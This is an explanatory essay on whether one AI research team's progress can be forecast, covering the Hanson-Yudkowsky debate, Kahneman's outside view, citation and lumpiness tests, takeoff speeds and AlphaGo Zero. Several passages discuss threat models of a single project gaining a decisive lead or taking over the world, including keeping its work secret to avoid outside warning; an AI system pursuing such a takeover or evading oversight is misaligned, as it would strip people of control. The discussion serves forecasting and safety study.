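# Can the progress of a single AI research team be forecast? What the outside evidence shows

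## Three different forecasts and the outside view

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and when. Much of the debate is about strong AI, a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI) or human-level AI. Some forecasts are about the technology itself, and some are about the whole industry. A smaller number are about how quickly a single research team, with its particular people and plan, will reach strong AI.

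The dispute over whether an outsider can answer that last question goes back to at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog for several weeks. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson thought that past inventions and economies provided considerable evidence about what one team could do, while Yudkowsky thought they provided little about a project of a new kind.

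### Ceiling, field and team

People use the word "progress" for three different things, and the 2008 debate contains all of them.

One forecast concerns the capability ceiling, the highest level of ability that physics, computation or the task itself allows. Yudkowsky made a claim about this ceiling in December 2008 by comparing the brain with computer hardware. He wrote that neurons run at less than a millionth of the speed of transistors, and that their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each synaptic operation gives off around a million times the minimum heat that thermodynamics allows for a one-bit operation at room temperature. He concluded that it should be physically possible to run a brain a million times faster without shrinking or cooling it.

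The ceiling may well be far above human ability, but somebody could reach it in 2040, in 2400 or never, and one laboratory could get there alone or forty together. Hanson replied that he felt like the woman in the Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how big the universe is. He granted that there was plenty of room for better designs than the brain, but wanted to know how easily and how fast anyone would find them.

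The pace of the whole field is a separate question, and it has been measured. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, keeps its own version of the index, which gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The difference doesn't show that OpenAI is pulling ahead, because the two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index. Nor does the 14-point trend show how any single laboratory progressed, since it would look the same whether one company set every record or five took turns.

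OpenAI's forecast of its own progress is an example of a forecast about one named team. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reported that the company hoped to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimated that its coding agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. Even if OpenAI meets its 2028 date exactly, a rival might have got there six months earlier or might be three years behind. OpenAI's success also wouldn't show how much better such a system could eventually become.

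A little notation helps to pin down how the three relate. Let C_i(t) be the ability of team i at time t, and let K be the ceiling. The frontier of the field is then

F(t) = max_i C_i(t),

the ability of whichever team is best at that moment, and F(t) can never exceed K. Someone who knows K knows only that F stays below it. Someone who knows F knows that no team stands higher and that at least one team stands exactly there, but doesn't know which one, or how far down the runner-up is. Hanson and Yudkowsky's quarrel was mostly about that gap. A local takeoff is a rapid rise in capability within one project, which leaves the rest of the world behind: a single C_i shoots up while the others carry on roughly as before.

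The three forecasts aren't wholly independent. A local takeoff would eventually appear in F as a jump, so a long record of smooth growth in F is some evidence that such jumps are rare. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because outsiders can only plot the models that laboratories choose to reveal.

### The curriculum team

The usual example of how to forecast a single team comes from 1976, when the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was leading a group writing a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year of Friday meetings they had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons, and felt they were doing well. He asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to submit a finished draft. The answers clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half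 to two and a half.

Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the group's expert on curriculum development and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education, about other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and how much longer they had needed from the same stage. Fox could think of quite a few such teams. About 40% of them had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten more years. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared in skills and resources, Fox said it was slightly below average.

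The group talked it over for a few minutes and went on working. The book took another eight years, and nobody ever used it. By the time it was finished, Kahneman had left the team and the country, and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm.

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky later named the two conflicting ways of forecasting used in that room. Forecasters who take the inside view predict how a case will turn out from its own plan, parts and causes. The group did this when it extrapolated from the number of chapters it had to write and the time the existing ones had taken. Forecasters who take the outside view set those details aside and predict from how similar past cases turned out. The past cases they judge similar enough are the reference class, which here means the teams Fox could remember. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that class. By Fox's rough count, the base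 rate of failure was 40%.

The inside view went wrong even though several people in the room studied judgment professionally. The early chapters were easier than the later ones, and the group had probably written them when it was most committed. Divorces, illnesses and trouble with the bureaucracy followed. Nobody could have predicted any one of these, but something of the kind is likely to happen in a long project, and a plan that lists only chapters allows no time for it. The other teams' records did include such delays, whatever their cause.

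Fox is the strangest case because he already knew the other teams' histories, yet his private estimate fell within the same optimistic range as everyone else's. He didn't connect the two until Kahneman asked. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attribute this to a general tendency to treat each problem as unique and so neglect the statistics of the past.

A forecaster who takes the outside view can still use the details of the case later. Kahneman calls the figure from the reference class a baseline prediction, which is the prediction to make when you know only the case's category, and he treats it as an anchor for later adjustment. If you are asked to guess the height of an unknown woman in New York, you should start from the average for women in the city. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you should guess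 higher. Fox's "below average" was an adjustment of this sort, and it made a grim forecast slightly worse.

Kahneman himself calls the close match between Fox's figures and the eight years a fluke that shouldn't count as evidence for the outside view. Fox gave those figures from memory, with no written records to support them. Kahneman argues more generally that, with a good reference class, the outside view gives a rough idea of where the answer lies and may show that the inside estimate isn't even close. Planners have adopted a more formal version, reference class forecasting, which is based on how comparable projects actually performed. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association recommended it in 2005 as an addition to traditional methods and thought it especially useful for non-routine projects.

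The outside view depends on a good reference class. Kahneman's question to Fox had an obvious one, other teams writing a new curriculum, and Fox had seen enough of them to give a range. There is no similar set of teams that have built strong AI, so a forecaster has to use a more distant comparison, and there are too many candidates. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls the resulting argument "reference class tennis" and parodies it. One side compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, which was slow. The other compares it to the evolution of humans from apes, which was fast by evolution's standards, or to the nuclear bomb, which went from impossible to city-destroying in a day. The parody ends with the claims that AI is slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle, and fast because it is dangerous like a tiger.

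### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about

Hanson was an economist at George Mason University who had also trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which later published the debate as a book. On 18 November 2008, before the main exchange began, Hanson wrote down what he thought their positions were.

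They agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it deserved thought now. They thought it would more likely than not appear within a century, though the rate of progress up to 2008 didn't strongly suggest it would arrive in the next few decades. They saw two feasible routes. Programmers could write it directly, with a few big insights and many small ones, or engineers could copy a human brain in software, which Hanson called emulation. They thought some people should be working on how to make such machines friendly. They also agreed that many people said silly things about the subject, and that it was better to ignore those people than to believe the opposite of whatever they said.

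The other two points of agreement were about method: long-term historical trends suggest what the future will be like, but not strongly, and mathematics and deep insight can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogy. Hanson thus began by granting that historical data had limits, even though he would spend the next month defending it.

Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly over which route would succeed first. Hanson expected brain emulation and Yudkowsky expected direct programming. Machine learning has since moved much faster than emulation, which counts against Hanson's forecast. Their largest disagreement, in Hanson's words, was over the chance that a single hand-coded system would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". Hanson put that chance at less than 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to put it at over 10%.

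The second number is Hanson's interpretation of Yudkowsky's view. In his reply, printed in the book, Yudkowsky did not dispute the number. He objected only that he was getting too much credit, because the statistician I. J. Good had proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion long before him.

Neither number makes the event likely, but they are further apart than they sound. In odds, 1% is 1 to 99 and 10% is 1 to 9, so to move someone from 1% to 10%, evidence would have to be eleven times as probable if the proposition is true as if it is false. A single historical case is unlikely to provide evidence that strong.

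The word "hand-coded" in the proposition is out of date, because programmers now train the leading AI systems on data instead of writing them rule by rule, but the word "single" is still relevant. By December Hanson had decided that the main point of disagreement was what he called locality. He could imagine the whole AI sector of the economy growing very quickly as many developers shared standards and built on one another's work, but he found it hard to imagine one project getting far ahead of the rest. Rapid growth of the whole field would therefore not have proved him wrong.

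Hanson took Yudkowsky's "suddenly" to mean within a few weeks. Yudkowsky answered that his core argument didn't need that speed, and that a rise lasting two years would matter just as much.

### Warning and control

The answer affects whether people outside the project would see its progress coming and whether a single group could end up far ahead of everyone else.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a clear account of what gradual and sudden AI progress would each mean. If AI improves gradually, people will notice that something enormous is happening before it gets out of control. They will be able to test systems slightly weaker than humans and will have time to involve governments. No single actor will decide the outcome, which makes it hard to steer. If the change is sudden, the conventional view may still be that strong AI is thirty years away on the day it arrives.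 Researchers would have to work out how to make it safe beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever had the first system would have complete control over what happened next.

That contrast combines speed with lead, but either can occur without the other. Several laboratories could improve very quickly at about the same pace, giving the world little warning and leaving no one in control. Or one laboratory could improve at an ordinary pace in secret and surprise everyone when it revealed its work. Yudkowsky made a version of this point to Hanson when he said it is much easier to argue that AIs won't zoom ahead of each other than that AIs as a group won't zoom ahead of humans. If he was right, AI could still go very badly for people without any local takeoff, a danger that Hanson's estimate of under 1% did not cover.

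In the comments on one of the last posts, Hanson wrote that if the rise took two years and the AI was visible after one, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky reminded him that they were talking about a single project. "Keeping security for two years may be difficult but is hardly unheard-of," he wrote. How much warning outsiders get therefore depends on secrecy as well as speed, so it can't be predicted from a growth curve alone.

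In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky met again in person to debate whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had controlled of theirs (*Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*). Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against it. Hanson still thought it quite unlikely that one team could find a design good enough to go from tiny to taking over the world within a few weeks.

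In 2008 he told Yudkowsky that somebody should be making plans for one lab taking over the world, even if the chances were rather small, and that he approved of Yudkowsky doing so. He worried that if too many people overestimated those chances, other possible futures would get less attention. He had the same complaint about global warming, which he considered real.

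## The case that outside data limits what one team can do

Hanson opened the 2008 debate with an imaginary tool company, to ask what would persuade a sensible investor that any single firm could outgrow the rest of the world. He put the chance of one AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%. He based that estimate mostly on what economists had written about growth and innovation, which he thought applied to an AI project much as it applied to any other.

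### UberTool and Engelbart's laboratory

People use tools to improve other tools, sometimes in a circle where tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the circle is short and each step helps a lot, all the tools can improve very quickly. Hanson called this a storm of mutual improvement. Such storms usually end soon, and by his count at most three in human history had effects large and lasting enough to change how fast the world economy grew.

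In the first post of the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discuss a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that it expects to improve one another unusually well. It wants millions of dollars to start. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The potential payoff is so large that even a tiny chance of success might justify the investment. Hanson asks what it would take to convince an investor that UberTool had even that chance.

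Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would have to be doing something on the scale of the invention of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard. He would also be suspicious if the company talked about discounted cash flows, because people who really believed in such a plan wouldn't act that way. So he had a test that a project could pass, and he thought AI might pass it. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds improving themselves was any more plausible than UberTool.

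The closest real case Hanson knew of was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse. His 1962 *Augmenting Human Intellect* proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. He then spent many years leading a skilled team that used its tools to develop better ones. The team built a working hypertext system (text with links, as on the web), networked computers and forerunners of today's graphical interfaces. In a single 1968 demonstration in San Francisco, Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and email.

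Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. His ideas greatly influenced computing, but the team came nowhere near displacing the rest of the industry. Hanson thought this was because the tools hadn't made the team radically more productive, even at improving tools. He doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from travelling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users, so a single team that has the big idea first may still be unable to supply the rest.

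Engelbart never said his team would take over the world, and his failure is weak statistical evidence. Teams in his position would fail 90% of the time if their chance of success were 10%, and 99% of the time if it were 1%. His failure is therefore only 1.1 times as probable at the lower success rate, and it would take about 24 such failures to favour that rate by ten to one. Hanson had only one, which he had picked himself. Hanson's explanation of the failure is more useful, because researchers can study other inventions to test whether most of the value comes from many small insights.

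Hanson also granted that small teams had at times suddenly acquired disproportionate power, but he couldn't recall one that had done it with tools that improved tools. Yudkowsky attributed the difference between Engelbart and the first human brains to what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output turns into a resource for its next round of work. A better mouse saves a programmer time but doesn't improve his brain. Hanson answered that he wasn't sure he understood the term and didn't see why earlier wins would help an AI project more than they helped a human team with good tools.

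### Fifteen factors in a race

A few days after UberTool, Hanson asked readers how much better the best product would be than the second best, the average or the worst if several firms competed to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed things that would widen or narrow the gap, and added several that Yudkowsky suggested.

| Factor | What it does to the gap |
|---|---|
| Resource variance | Wider when some competitors have much more to spend |
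| Cumulative advantage | Wider when past wins make the next win easier |
| Grab it first | Wider when a resource is cheap to seize and defend compared with its value |
| Competitor count | With more competitors, a smaller lead over the second best and a larger one over the average |
| Competitor effort | Wider when firms work longer, or spend more, before anyone compares results |
| Lumpy design | Wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices |
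| Interdependence | Narrower when firms buy from each other, since a winner's suppliers gain too |
| Information leaks | Narrower, because rivals copy the leader |
| Shared standards | Narrower, because rivals can make better use of what leaks |
| Legal barriers | Wider if they stop firms sharing standards, information or inputs |
| Antitrust | Narrower if society stops a few firms winning too much |
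| Sharing deals | Unclear: part-owners of each other share more but mind losing less |
| Niche density | More losers survive when each can find its own niche |
| Quality sensitivity | Wider in sales when buyers care a lot about small differences |
| Network effects | Wider in sales when users want whatever everyone else has |

Having many competitors keeps the leader's margin small only if extreme results are rare enough. If each firm's quality is a random draw from the same bell curve, the better of two firms leads the other by 1.13 standard deviations on average. With ten firms, the best leads the second best by only 0.54, although it leads the average firm by 1.54. But if the distribution has a long enough tail of extreme results, adding competitors can widen the winner's lead, because someone is more likely to hit an extreme.

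Hanson thought information leaks and shared standards mattered most in the historical comparison. The first successful form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, while many rivals of the pioneers of farming and industry survived. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking much more easily than it once did, which he took as a good sign for the future.

Yudkowsky accepted every factor on Hanson's original list, but he focused mostly on cumulative advantage, recursivity and differences in how competitors are built, while Hanson focused mostly on leaks and standards. The list doesn't weight the factors, so it can't be used to tell who is right. In AI, competitor effort also counts against Hanson, because a laboratory that spends years and billions of dollars before anyone outside can test the result has had plenty of time to diverge from its rivals. Leaks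 count against him too, because a laboratory can reduce them by publishing less.

### First movers in earlier transitions

Hanson's other main evidence covers a much longer period. His June 2008 post *Outside View of Singularity* counts four times when a new and faster kind of growth appeared with little warning: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. Growth was fairly steady in between. Hanson's *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum, puts the human population at about 10,000 when the hunting and gathering era began and about 4 million when it ended, which is a doubling roughly every 230,000 years.

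Hanson thought, based on these statistics, that the world might be overdue for another transition. It would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double in somewhere between a week and a month. He looked at how much the first movers had gained in each past transition to judge how much of that growth a single project might get.

The day before, in *History of Transition Inequality*, he had roughly estimated those gains. The first lineage of multicellular organisms was probably tiny, but it soon dominated the metabolism of life on Earth. Everyone alive today descends from human populations that shrank, at a few points, to at most a few thousand people, and later waves out of Africa almost completely displaced earlier ones. Farmers gained less, contributing about 20–50% of the population in Europe, Africa and Bali after the switch to farming. The rest came from locals who had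 learned to farm quickly enough to survive.

Industry gave its pioneers the smallest advantage of all, at least in descendants. Western Europe had about 18% of the world's population in 1500. Hanson thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive today descend from those Europeans, so he put their relative gain at less than a factor of 2.5. (Half divided by 18% is nearer 2.8, but the point survives.)

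Counting descendants makes the industrial lead look small. Hanson acknowledged that Western Europe gained more in economic output, and one commenter objected that the inequality that matters is in power. People who worry about one laboratory getting far ahead aren't worried about its staff having more descendants. The winners in the series are also, in turn, a lineage, groups of migrating farmers, and half a continent, none of which is much like a team of engineers.

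Hanson offered three reasons for the shrinking gains. First, if a first mover's lead lasts for a fixed fraction of the economy's doubling time, faster growth leaves its lineage fewer generations in which to crowd out the others. Second, people got better at sharing information, so a new idea could spread without its inventors replacing everyone else. Third, competitors came to depend on one another, and as this dependence spread over larger areas, small groups found it harder to displace anyone. Britain, for example, started the industrial revolution but didn't gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe, whose economies were tied to its own.

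He admitted that the first reason is sensitive to changes in generation time, which is a problem because software can be copied in minutes. He considered the trends behind the other two fairly robust, and concluded that the next transition would bring only moderate inequality, not an AI in a basement taking over the world. A commenter replied that farming and industrial techniques are hard to hide from neighbours, whereas code that a company keeps on its own server is extremely difficult to copy. This is a good objection, because the second reason depends on information continuing to leak, and a single team can choose to keep its work secret.

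Hanson didn't treat the growth series as a law either. When Yudkowsky asked in November 2008 how surprised he would be if it failed to continue, Hanson put the probability that it wouldn't continue roughly as before at between a half and a quarter, which he called only one or two bits of surprise. The transitions alone therefore can't easily justify an estimate below 1% for the chance of one AI taking over. If the pattern has a 25% chance of breaking, the chance of a takeover after a break would have to be below 4%, even if there were no chance of one otherwise. The history of farming can't show that the chance is that low, so Hanson needed evidence about how innovation works now.

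### Lumpiness and the citation test

How far one team can get ahead depends partly on lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. A team that finds a very large advance and keeps it private can jump ahead of everyone. If nearly all advances are small, a team would need to find a great many of them before its rivals to do the same. Hanson has said that unusually lumpy AI progress is the main reason he understands for expecting one system to get far ahead.

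In September 2019, Robin Hanson discussed the evidence with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says the literature on innovation finds that most innovation consists of many small advances, with an occasional bigger one. As an example, he recalled a record of the best locomotive in service at each date since about 1800. Progress wasn't perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas also usually need many small ones before they work properly, which spreads their effect over time.

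Hanson had proposed a way to check whether AI research was different in March 2018. Researchers cite important papers more often than minor ones, so a field with unusually large advances should have an unusually unequal distribution of citations. Fields differ in how much their authors cite, which has to come out first. If a paper has c citations, and papers from the same field and year average c₀, its relative score is

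x = c / c₀.

Dividing a paper's citations by the average for its field gives a paper with 30 citations in a field that averages 15 the same score, 2, as a paper with 6 citations in a field that averages 3. Hanson quoted a review in *Science* which reported that, after this adjustment, the distributions for most fields lie on the same curve. The curve is roughly lognormal, so the logarithm of the score roughly follows a bell curve.

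A lognormal curve can still be very unequal. If the natural logarithm of the citation score has a standard deviation of 1, the top 1% of papers get about 9% of all citations and the top 10% get about 39%. If progress in machine learning were much lumpier than in other fields, its top papers should take a visibly larger share of citations than top papers elsewhere. Hanson thought there would be enough papers to detect this even if machine learning were the only unusual field and had been unusual for only the last five years. He predicted no big deviation but didn't present a separate count for machine learning.

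A few weeks later Hanson noted a weakness in the test, which is that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. Suppose the ten advances in one field have sizes from 1 to 10, while another field has nine advances of about size 1 and one of size 1,000. If the best paper in a field always gets 100 citations, the second best 60 and so on down, the two fields will have identical citation curves. Hanson thought it would be surprising, and therefore unlikely, for citations to depend only on rank.

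This seems more likely than Hanson suggests. If citations tracked the size of advances, the common curve would mean that nearly every field is equally lumpy, which is also surprising. By 2019 Hanson allowed that lumpiness might vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense" that citations don't show. The review he quoted also describes a model in which papers that already have many citations are more likely to attract new ones, so a good part of the inequality comes from fame. Since citations follow nearly the same curve in every field, they may not measure what Hanson wanted to measure.

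A more basic problem with using citations to forecast one team's progress is that other researchers can cite only what a laboratory publishes. A company has most reason to keep secret the advance that would let it pull ahead, and a secret advance would have no citations. Hanson suggested that patents might be more directly relevant, since there are data on how much they are worth. He asked, but did not answer, whether patents in computer science and AI were more unequal in value than others. Patents would also miss a secret advance, because a company has to disclose an invention to patent it.

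### What happens when many gains add up

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later joined Hanson on the gradualist side and, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, became its main advocate, although he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed counting a takeoff as gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside ordinary experience.

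Christiano's reason was that people make steady progress on whatever they are trying hard to improve. He was answering the argument that AI might make a leap like the one humans made when they became far more capable than chimpanzees within a few million years. In his reply, which Ngo quotes in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano says that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or passing on culture, so there could easily have been simple changes left to make that would greatly improve those abilities. AI developers, he argues, are trying to make their systems useful all along, so they will pick up such improvements as they go.

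Christiano accepted that a sudden shift in what gets optimised often happens while a single model is being trained, but he didn't expect one across the machine learning community as a whole. His argument is therefore better evidence about the field than about one laboratory's next model. His test doesn't measure the progress of individual teams either, since world output could double in four years with one company owning most of the AI responsible.

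Google DeepMind used a more detailed version of the same reasoning in its safety planning in April 2025. When thousands of researchers try to improve one thing, they divide it into smaller problems. Some are complements, so solving one doesn't help much until someone solves the others. Others are substitutes, so overall progress is the sum of many separate gains, which are unlikely to all be unusually large at once. Researchers also tend to take the easy gains first, which leaves fewer big ones for later.

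The arithmetic for substitutes is simple. Let a team's progress be the sum of n independent gains, each with mean m and a standard deviation that is also m, so that individual gains are quite unpredictable. The total has mean nm. Variances add for independent gains, so the total has variance nm² and standard deviation m√n. Its spread relative to its mean is

m√n / nm = 1/√n.

The relative spread is 10% with 100 gains and 50% with 4. Lumpiness matters so much to Hanson's case because a team's success is far harder to predict when it depends on four discoveries than when it depends on a hundred.

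The same calculation gives a rough estimate of the leading team's advantage. Suppose ten equally good teams each add up 100 gains of this kind. On average, the best team leads the second best by 0.54 standard deviations, or about 5% of a typical team's total progress. If the teams have worked at a steady pace for ten years, that lead is about six months.

A six-month lead would matter more after the next economic transition than it does in the lawnmower industry. Hanson expected the economy to then double every week to month, and at one doubling a month it would grow 64-fold in six months. His argument from past transitions assumed that the first mover's lead would shrink along with the doubling time. If rivals still need six months to catch up, averaging their gains won't keep them close in ability.

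The 1/√n rule also assumes that the gains are independent. Suppose instead that every pair has a correlation of ρ. The relative spread becomes

√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n),

which for 100 gains and a correlation of only 0.1 is 33%, over three times as much. Adding more gains hardly helps, because the spread never falls below √ρ, about 32% here. Where the correlation comes from makes a difference. If every team buys the same better chips, they all speed up together and nobody pulls ahead. If one team's early discovery makes its later discoveries easier, the extra spread is a real gap between that team and its rivals. This is cumulative advantage again, the factor Yudkowsky cared about most.

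Very unequal gains cause a different problem. If gains followed the lognormal curve in the citation example, the spread for 100 independent gains would rise only from 10% to 13%, so the ordinary inequality of research isn't enough to undermine the argument. But if the chance of a gain larger than x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5, the variance is infinite, and halving the relative spread takes eight times as many gains instead of four. If the chance falls only as 1/√x, the largest single gain makes up more than half of the total on average, even when there are a great many gains. Which case applies depends on how common extremely large gains are, and ordinary citation counts provide little evidence about that, while the record of past technological jumps provides more.

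Progress that depends on complements can still come in jumps, even when the work is gradual. A commenter on Hanson's citation post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. It required many small improvements, none of which raised the maximum yield of a nuclear device on its own. When the parts came together, the yield went from zero to 22 kilotons.

DeepMind's version has two limits. DeepMind acknowledges that a large enough change of method could create a new set of problems to which the old rate of progress doesn't apply. It also expects ability to rise smoothly with inputs (computing power, data and research effort), but not necessarily with calendar time. Averaging limits how far a team can get ahead by luck, but a team that suddenly had ten times the inputs could still move up the smooth curve and leave the others behind.

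Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in September 2021. Yudkowsky's main objection was that a system can share 95% of another's technology and have far less than 10% of its effect. He noted that the first nuclear reactor had an almost critical predecessor, but only an hour earlier. The Wright brothers also built prototypes, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He asked which earlier company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and reached a tenth of Amazon's market value.

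These are good counterexamples to the idea that small differences in design always have small effects. They are weaker evidence of how often large effects happen, since Yudkowsky chose them because they were abrupt. Ngo set out to criticise Christiano's argument about evolution, but ended up moving only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a real AI result to which both sides could apply their views. The program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it played better than the versions that had studied them. Yudkowsky thought this fit his view much better than Hanson's, because the program improved without any of the knowledge about Go that people had built up over centuries, and it did so very fast, without even needing to rewrite its own code.

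In a later podcast, Yudkowsky called the result strong evidence against Hanson's view. He summarised that view as the claim that AI must progress slowly because it has to duplicate the work of human civilisation. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson had argued that such systems were still narrow and that things would change once they became general. Yudkowsky asked in response what could change Hanson's mind short of the world ending. Hanson proposed the citation test partly to answer that question.

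In response to AlphaGo Zero, Hanson argued that one big research gain shouldn't much change estimates of how often gains of each size occur, just as one unusually big earthquake shouldn't much change those estimates for earthquakes. He said two big gains in a row would be stronger evidence.

Some invented numbers show how much stronger the evidence from two large advances is than the evidence from one. Suppose an advance this large happens once in ten years on average on Hanson's view, and once in two years on Yudkowsky's. Over five years, the chance of at least one is 39% on Hanson's view and 92% on Yudkowsky's, so seeing at least one favours Yudkowsky by 2.3 to 1. The chance of at least two is 9% on Hanson's view and 71% on Yudkowsky's, which favours Yudkowsky by almost 8 to 1. Hanson was right that a single case shouldn't settle the matter, but it is still some evidence for Yudkowsky's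 view.

Hanson's reply works only if his view already allowed for an advance of that size. A single man four metres tall would be enough to refute the belief that human heights follow a narrow bell curve. Hanson said that his view did allow for such an advance. Talking to AI Impacts in 2019 about AlphaGo, the earlier program, he accepted that it was a lump, out of line with the idea that all teams progress equally at all times. But he didn't think it was out of line with the lumps in computing over the previous 70 years.

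Yudkowsky held that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and still broke the trend in Go. Christiano doubted that the jump was as big as Yudkowsky believed. In a later conversation in 2021, which the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra also joined, he suggested looking at chess instead. He asked Yudkowsky whether he had a sense of how chess programs had improved over time, and whether neural networks would make a noticeable jump on a graph of that progress. Many people had worked on computer chess for decades, so it is a better test of what happens when a field is already trying hard.

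AlphaGo Zero's progress may have looked sudden partly because outsiders saw only the versions DeepMind chose to announce, while its staff could follow the progress from one internal version to the next. A firm that improves steadily for two years and publishes once will appear to have made two years' progress in a day. If so, AlphaGo Zero is poor evidence that research advances in large jumps. This explanation doesn't help an outsider forecast the next such firm's progress, though, because he still learns of it only when the firm announces it.

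### The separate claim about a century

Hanson also forecast when human-level AI would arrive, and that forecast has held up much worse. In 2019 he told AI Impacts that it was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He first made the estimate in 2012 by asking AI researchers how much progress they thought their own fields had made and calculating how long the rest would take at the same rate.

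Lumpiness also affects this forecast, but in a different way. If strong AI arrived in one big lump, with an average wait of two centuries, the chance of it arriving in any given year, including the next, would be about 0.5%. If it comes from many small steps, it will take roughly the expected time, perhaps 10% more or less, and an early surprise is much less likely. Hanson favored the second view, and thought that if people had needed many decades to get halfway, they were most unlikely to finish in the next five years.

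The time spent on the first half of the work predicts the time needed for the second half only if the pace stays about the same. The money and computing power going into AI have increased enormously since 2012. In 2019 Hanson said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who thought strong AI was almost there. In 2026, as Chen reported, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an automated research intern. It now hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The claim about the intern is OpenAI's assessment of its own work, and a research intern is a long way from a system that can do most of what people do. Still, a forecast of a century or more is much harder to defend than it was in 2019.

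His claim about single teams could still be right, since several laboratories could get there at about the same time. But this evidence counts against part of his method, because he also used the outside view to estimate the date. He told AI Impacts that the current boom didn't look different from those of the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s, when people had also been very impressed by the demonstrations.

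## The case that a first-of-its-kind project cannot be timed from outside data

Three years before their debate, Yudkowsky told Hanson that nobody could use statistics about the past to date the arrival of strong AI, near or far. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that an outside view needs past cases so alike that they are nearly repeat draws from one distribution. Kahneman's curriculum team had such cases, since Fox could remember other teams doing much the same job. Strong AI has none, and Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who put a number on its date was "just... plain... screwed". He didn't accept analogies as a substitute, because people tend to choose an analogy after deciding what answer they want.

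### Three kinds of problem

Yudkowsky set out the position more fully in a November 2008 post, *The Weak Inside View*, printed in Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson had proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves, which surprised Yudkowsky because it had never occurred to him that the theory should produce numbers. The post divides forecasting problems into three kinds.

For some problems, people can predict each part precisely, even if nobody has done the whole thing before. Engineers could plot the path of the first moon rocket before its launch, and they can check a chip design before it is made. Yudkowsky called this kind of prediction the strong inside view.

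Other problems resemble many earlier ones in which planners were too optimistic and unexpected trouble was common. For these, Yudkowsky agreed with Kahneman that the outside view works better. He was stricter than Kahneman, because he thought planners shouldn't even try to adjust for the reasons they expect this time to go better.

Some problems are new because the underlying causes have changed. Nobody can calculate the answer from the parts, and past cases had different causes, so people who try to use them end up arguing about which cases count. Yudkowsky thought the best anyone could do was to picture the causes at work and draw loose conclusions, and only where the evidence was heavily on one side. He called this the weak inside view. It might support the claim that progress should speed up, but not the claim that its doubling time should halve.

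Yudkowsky put strong AI among the new problems because it would change what produces technology. His example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of a chip's computing power. The human engineers who produced that trend have all thought at about the same speed. If minds running a million times faster took over the design work, figures from the human period wouldn't describe what came next. He was confident that progress would be faster, but he wouldn't say how much faster, or even that it would still be exponential, since computing power might rise rapidly to the limits of physics and stop there.

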